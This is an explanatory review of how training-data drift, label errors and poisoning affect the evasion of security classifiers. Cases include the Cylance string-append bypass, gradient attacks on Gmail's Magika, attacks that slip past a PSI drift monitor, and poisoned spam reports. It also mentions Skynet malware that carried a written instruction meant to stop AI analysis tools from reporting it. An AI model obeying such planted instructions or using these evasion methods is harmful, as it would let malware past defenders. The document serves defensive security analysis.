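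The researchers used the same patterns to attack classifiers trained on clean and poisoned data, so the difference in results shows how much the poisoning added to ordinary evasion. The table gives results at the smallest limit on changes, for patterns the attacker designed using either a substitute classifier or a small substitute drift model. These figures are for the malware classifier alone.

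| Files and source of the pattern | Success, clean training data | Success, poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, substitute classifier | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, substitute drift model | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Android, substitute classifier | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, substitute drift model | 72.2% | 87.3% |

Poisoned files made up about 3% of the Windows training data and 5% of the Android data. On Android, poisoning clearly made the classifier easier to fool with the chosen pattern. On Windows, it made the pattern from the substitute classifier more effective, but it made the pattern from the small drift model less effective at all four limits on changes. Clean-label poisoning therefore does not always strengthen the attack it is meant for.

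When the drift detector, CADE, had also trained on the poisoned files, adding more of them could lower the attack's overall success rate. CADE represents each file as a short list of numbers, which must preserve enough detail to reconstruct the file. Yang and colleagues found that, as the number of poisoned files grew, CADE could place files with the pattern further from the centre of the harmless class. Malware carrying the pattern then looked more unusual and was more likely to reach an analyst.

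These experiments assume that every file added during retraining is poisoned, which favours the attacker. They also assume that analysts label each one correctly, which rules out the kind of mislabelling that was so damaging in Košťál and Jureček's experiments.

Some companies monitor a detector's scores as a whole instead of looking for individual unusual files. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), divides the scores into ranges and compares the share in each range at two different times:

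$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (c_b - r_b)\ln\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

Here r is the earlier share of files in range b, and c is the later share. The index is zero if the shares don't change, and about 0.08 if the share in the higher of two ranges grows from 10% to 20%.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested whether a white-box attacker could evade a detector without triggering a monitor. They used an index to compare the detector's scores for malware before and after alteration. With very small changes, an ordinary attack produced an index of 0.0025, and penalising the distance between the original and altered files reduced it to 0.0008. The monitor flagged neither attack. Another penalty, meant to keep whole batches of altered files similar to the originals, raised the index to between 0.018 and 0.067, and the monitor flagged all three versions of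 that attack.

Allowing larger changes made attacks succeed more often but also disturbed the scores more. Acharya and Zhang altered the numerical features that describe a file and did not build working programs. An attacker who had to keep the malware functional would have fewer changes to choose from.

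## Evidence from security classifiers in use

In an experiment, researchers choose the fault in the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained on sound data. Security companies rarely publish their training data, and outsiders cannot make this comparison for a commercial product. Cases from real use can still show how attackers get past a classifier and whether anyone traced the failure to the data, but not how much the data contributed.

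### A malware detector misled by a video game

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, got malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The product converted each program into 7,000 features and scored it from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). Many features depended on which strings, or runs of text, appeared in the file. The product also had a whitelist of program families to treat as harmless, including an online game.

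The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of text from its main program and appended it to Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. This raised Mimikatz's score from −852 to +999. Mimikatz still worked because the researchers had only added to the file.

They then cut the added text down to the 60 KB that the model recognised and tried it on 384 malicious files. When they added several copies to each file, 88.54% passed as harmless. One of them told SearchSecurity that the project had taken about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

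BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed that the bypass was universal, writing that manipulating one type of feature could mislead the model "in limited circumstances". The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, reports that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, and adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

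The training data may have played a part. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had whitelisted the game after wrongly blocking it, then retrained the model to recognise it, which could have taught the model to give the game's text too much weight. The researchers tried the game because of this guess, but their success doesn't confirm it, and text from other games worked too. Even if they were right, the label was correct, because the game is harmless. The model had relied on text that was probably a good sign of a harmless program until someone pasted it into malware, much like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task, which make a model accurate but easy to fool.

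Correcting labels or collecting newer files would therefore probably not have stopped the attack. Training on malware with harmless text pasted into it might have stopped it, but that is adversarial training. BlackBerry instead added checks for tampering to the product, changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Skylight Cyber's chief executive likewise told SearchSecurity that a proper fix would need different features and much less reliance on strings before any retraining.

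It is less clear how well the fix worked. At the company's request, the testing firm SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight Cyber's technique and others. The updated product caught every variation, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). But in the same month Skylight Cyber reported that its bypass still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade the product by manipulating the remaining features. It based this judgment on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

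### The file router in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack on part of Gmail's malware scanning, carried out with Google's permission. The target was Magika, a neural network with no reported fault in its training data. Gmail uses Magika to identify the type of an attached file, which helps it send the file to the right specialised scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

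Google adopted Magika because it identified files more accurately than older rule-based tools, raising the F1 score by 12%. But Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and the public version had the same parameters as Gmail's, so the researchers could use its gradients. They changed 13 unneeded bytes in each file, which made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats without breaking them. Magika's accuracy evidently didn't protect it, though the older tools were also easy to fool.

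Nasr and colleagues also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account they owned. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs missed and removed its file extension so that Gmail would not send it straight to the PDF scanner. The test shows that the whole attack can work, but not how often.

The study also found that ordinary retraining helps little. The researchers trained copies of Magika on similar data but with different random starting values. With ten bytes changed, an attack built on one copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target model itself. An attacker could recover much of that difference by training several copies and fooling them all at once. Retraining on equally good data mainly hides the model's exact parameters. Google has since deployed a version with a purpose-built defence. Even a well-resourced attacker needs to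 change 50 bytes to fool this version 20% of the time.

### False reports and planted ransomware

Spammers have tried to degrade the training data of Gmail's spam filter by adding false labels, a form of poisoning. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google security researcher, describes advanced spammer groups that reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

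Bursztein does not report whether any of the attempts worked. If one had, the filter would have let the spammers' usual messages through unaltered, which is an ordinary error. The filter would have become easier to fool only if spammers could also disguise messages it still caught to look like the falsely reported ones.

Bursztein also describes an evasion attempt that didn't require poisoning. A spammer discovered that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments, and added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains. As in the Cylance case, the attacker tried to disguise bad content by adding material that the classifier associated with harmless items.

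Poisoned spam reports can do serious damage in principle. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an earlier spam filter, useless. They also designed attacks that kept a victim from receiving particular emails. These attacks make the filter block legitimate email, which is the opposite of evasion, so a filter can be badly poisoned without letting more spam through.

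The VirusTotal case in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also seems to involve the opposite of evasion. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had made many variants of one file with a tool that rewrites program code, then uploaded them within a short time. The variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, all were recorded as compiled at the same time, and some did not run.

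According to *VirusTotal Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, several antivirus companies classified the files as ransomware anyway, which poisoned the data used to train detectors. The ATLAS record lists no sources for the case and doesn't give any detector's performance before or after the poisoning.

A broken file that does nothing is harmless, so labelling it ransomware is a false alarm. In Sanyal and colleagues' theory, such a label makes similar harmless files vulnerable, and an attacker could then get them blocked. To help malware escape, malicious files would have to be labelled harmless. The case is evidence that outsiders can plant files in security data, but not that doing so made any detector easier to evade.

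### Which security labels are wrong

When malware labels come from a vote on VirusTotal, the number of flags required affects which mistakes occur. Suppose each of 70 antivirus programs wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, independently of the others. If two flags are enough to label a file malicious, about 16% of harmless files get the wrong label. If four are required, about 0.5% do.

The stricter rule can mislabel new malware at first, because antivirus programs take time to recognise it. Suppose three programs flag a new family on its first day and 20 flag it a month later. A threshold of two labels the family "malicious" from the start, but a threshold of four labels it "harmless" until a fourth program flags it. Any detector trained before then learns the wrong label.

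Antivirus programs don't make mistakes independently. Several may flag the same unusual but harmless program, and most may miss the same well-disguised malware. Errors in security labels therefore probably cluster on new malware families and disguised files, rather than spreading evenly as uniform noise would. False user reports cluster on whichever messages a spammer wants delivered.

In Paleka and Sanyal's theory, labelling errors concentrated on rare examples make few inputs vulnerable to adversarial attack, which may be why human labelling mistakes hardly affected the robustness of their CIFAR-10 network. This is less reassuring for security classifiers, because a new malware family may be rare in the training data but common among the files that arrive the following month.

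Attackers can also imitate the mislabelled files. A detector that has learned to treat one malware family as harmless will miss that family without any evasion. It becomes easier to fool if attackers can make other malware resemble that family, for instance by running it through the same disguising tool, as in Košťál and Jureček's poisoning tests. For an operator, the overall error rate is therefore less of a concern than malicious files labelled harmless that share traits an attacker can copy.

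### How attackers evade detectors in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, compared research on adversarial examples with what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a detector that a security company was using to find phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples in July 2022, according to Apruzzese's slides on the study.

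According to MITRE ATLAS, the detector combined several image classifiers, one of which looked for pages that imitated known brands. Some attackers fooled that classifier by making simple changes to the brands' logos by hand, but the other classifiers still caught the sites.

Other evidence also suggests that real attackers rely on simple methods. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus programs on the market, or disguise documents until nothing detects them. ATLAS includes malware called Skynet that carried a written instruction meant to stop AI-based analysis tools from reporting it. The instruction failed on every language model that the security company Check Point tried. By contrast, researchers carried out the Cylance bypass and an evasion of Proofpoint's email filter, for which they first built a copycat model. ATLAS therefore classes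 both as exercises.

Apruzzese and colleagues' search may have missed more sophisticated attacks. The 9,000 samples lay close to the detector's decision boundary, so they would not have included pages that made the detector confidently wrong, as strong adversarial examples can. Incident databases also omit attacks that nobody notices.

Researchers disagree about how often attackers could use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a network intrusion detector or freely query it, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are even less practical against detectors that change over time. But Cylance shipped its model to customers'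 computers and Google published Magika's parameters, so an attacker could have obtained either model. Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a real setting in which an attacker would benefit from using gradients.

Laboratory accuracy under a white-box attack such as PGD doesn't predict how many attacks will succeed against a product with several layers of defence. Tests with low-effort alterations, such as McFadden and colleagues' random code additions, may be more informative about the effect of degraded data. A weakness that matters only under a strong white-box attack may make little difference to a company whose attackers edit logos by hand.

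### What official guidance and VentureBeat claim

Official sources tend to describe more specific dangers than the TechRadar article does. NIST's taxonomy separates poisoning from evasion. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of cyber defences, describes backdoors. A backdoor can work in a model that is no easier to fool in other ways, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

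Allied government agencies issued joint AI Data Security guidance on May 22, 2025. According to *Data poisoning*, an explainer by the security company Vectra AI, the guidance also covers "frontrunning", in which an attacker inserts malicious content into a crowd-sourced site just before someone copies the site for training. How this affects a model's vulnerability to evasion depends on what the attacker inserts.

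The CERT Coordination Center's notice on Cylance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsored, attributes the evasion to the model's over-reliance on specific details, which it describes as a common weakness of machine learning. It does not mention poor training data. The explanation is based on the bypass itself and research on other neural networks, not on a comparison of detectors trained on better and worse data. The notice advises companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, to scan files at more than one point in the network, and to test their models with published attack tools.

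A VentureBeat article by Zac Amos comes closer to the TechRadar claim. Amos writes that undetected data drift creates vulnerabilities in security models and that adversaries "actively exploit this weakness". His example is from 2024, when attackers sent millions of forged emails past an email protection service. But he writes that they did it "by exploiting misconfigurations in the system", and nothing in the example suggests that the classifiers had been trained on outdated emails or that training on newer emails would have helped.

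Amos's broader warning is sounder than his example. McFadden and colleagues' outdated detectors missed more new malware and were easier to evade, which supports the warning, but the newer malware may have been easier to disguise.

### Choosing between old and recent data

The two articles give operators different advice. The TechRadar author recommends keeping "clean" datasets from before generative AI and periodically retraining on them, though he also recommends adding new human-made content. Amos recommends retraining on more recent data.

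Relying on the old data would be dangerous for a malware detector. McFadden and colleagues' detectors trained on apps from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, missed almost all the malware from 2024. Old data may not be clean either. The ATLAS record dates the VirusTotal case to 2020, so a collection that ended in 2021 could contain the planted files.

Excluding machine-made content from training data could also remove examples that a detector needs. ATLAS describes malware called LAMEHUG that used a language model to write its malicious commands, and spammers can use similar models to write their messages. A detector has to learn these attacks because they are real. The worry about model collapse applies to synthetic examples that stand in for real ones.

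Recent data has more labels that may still change and gives attackers more opportunities to plant files. Waiting a few months for the labels to settle would leave the detector out of date. A reasonable compromise is to train on recent files immediately, rescan them later and retrain with the corrected labels. Older files with well-established labels can stay in the training set, except for some that should be held out for testing.

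To guard against poisoned reports, Bursztein recommends that operators limit how much training data any small group of users can supply, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and require it to pass a "golden dataset" of verified attacks and normal content before release. Comparing consecutive versions can miss what Vectra AI calls "boiling frog" poisoning, in which an attacker makes many small changes over a long period. A fixed golden dataset is more likely to reveal the accumulated damage. Vectra AI also describes attacks that harm a model's performance on one kind of input without changing its overall results, so operators need separate results for each malware family or type of message.

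| Fault | Useful check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Test on the newest files, in date order | Known malware altered to evade the detector |
| Labels that are still changing | Rescan recent files and retrain | Malware that antivirus programs continue to miss |
| False user reports | Limit each user's share of the data | Reports from many bought or stolen accounts |
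| Batches of planted files | Look for near-copies with the same compile time | Varied files planted slowly |
| Damage from a new training set | Compare with the previous model and use a golden dataset | Hidden triggers and file types missing from the tests |
| Features that attackers can easily change | Attack the finished detector | Techniques that the testers did not try |

Only the last check would likely have found the weaknesses in Cylance and Magika, where nobody has shown that the data was stale, mislabelled or planted. The operator has to repeat it after every update, using simple additions of harmless material as well as gradient attacks. The updates should include correctly labelled altered malware, because McFadden and colleagues found that new data without it undid part of the protection from adversarial training.
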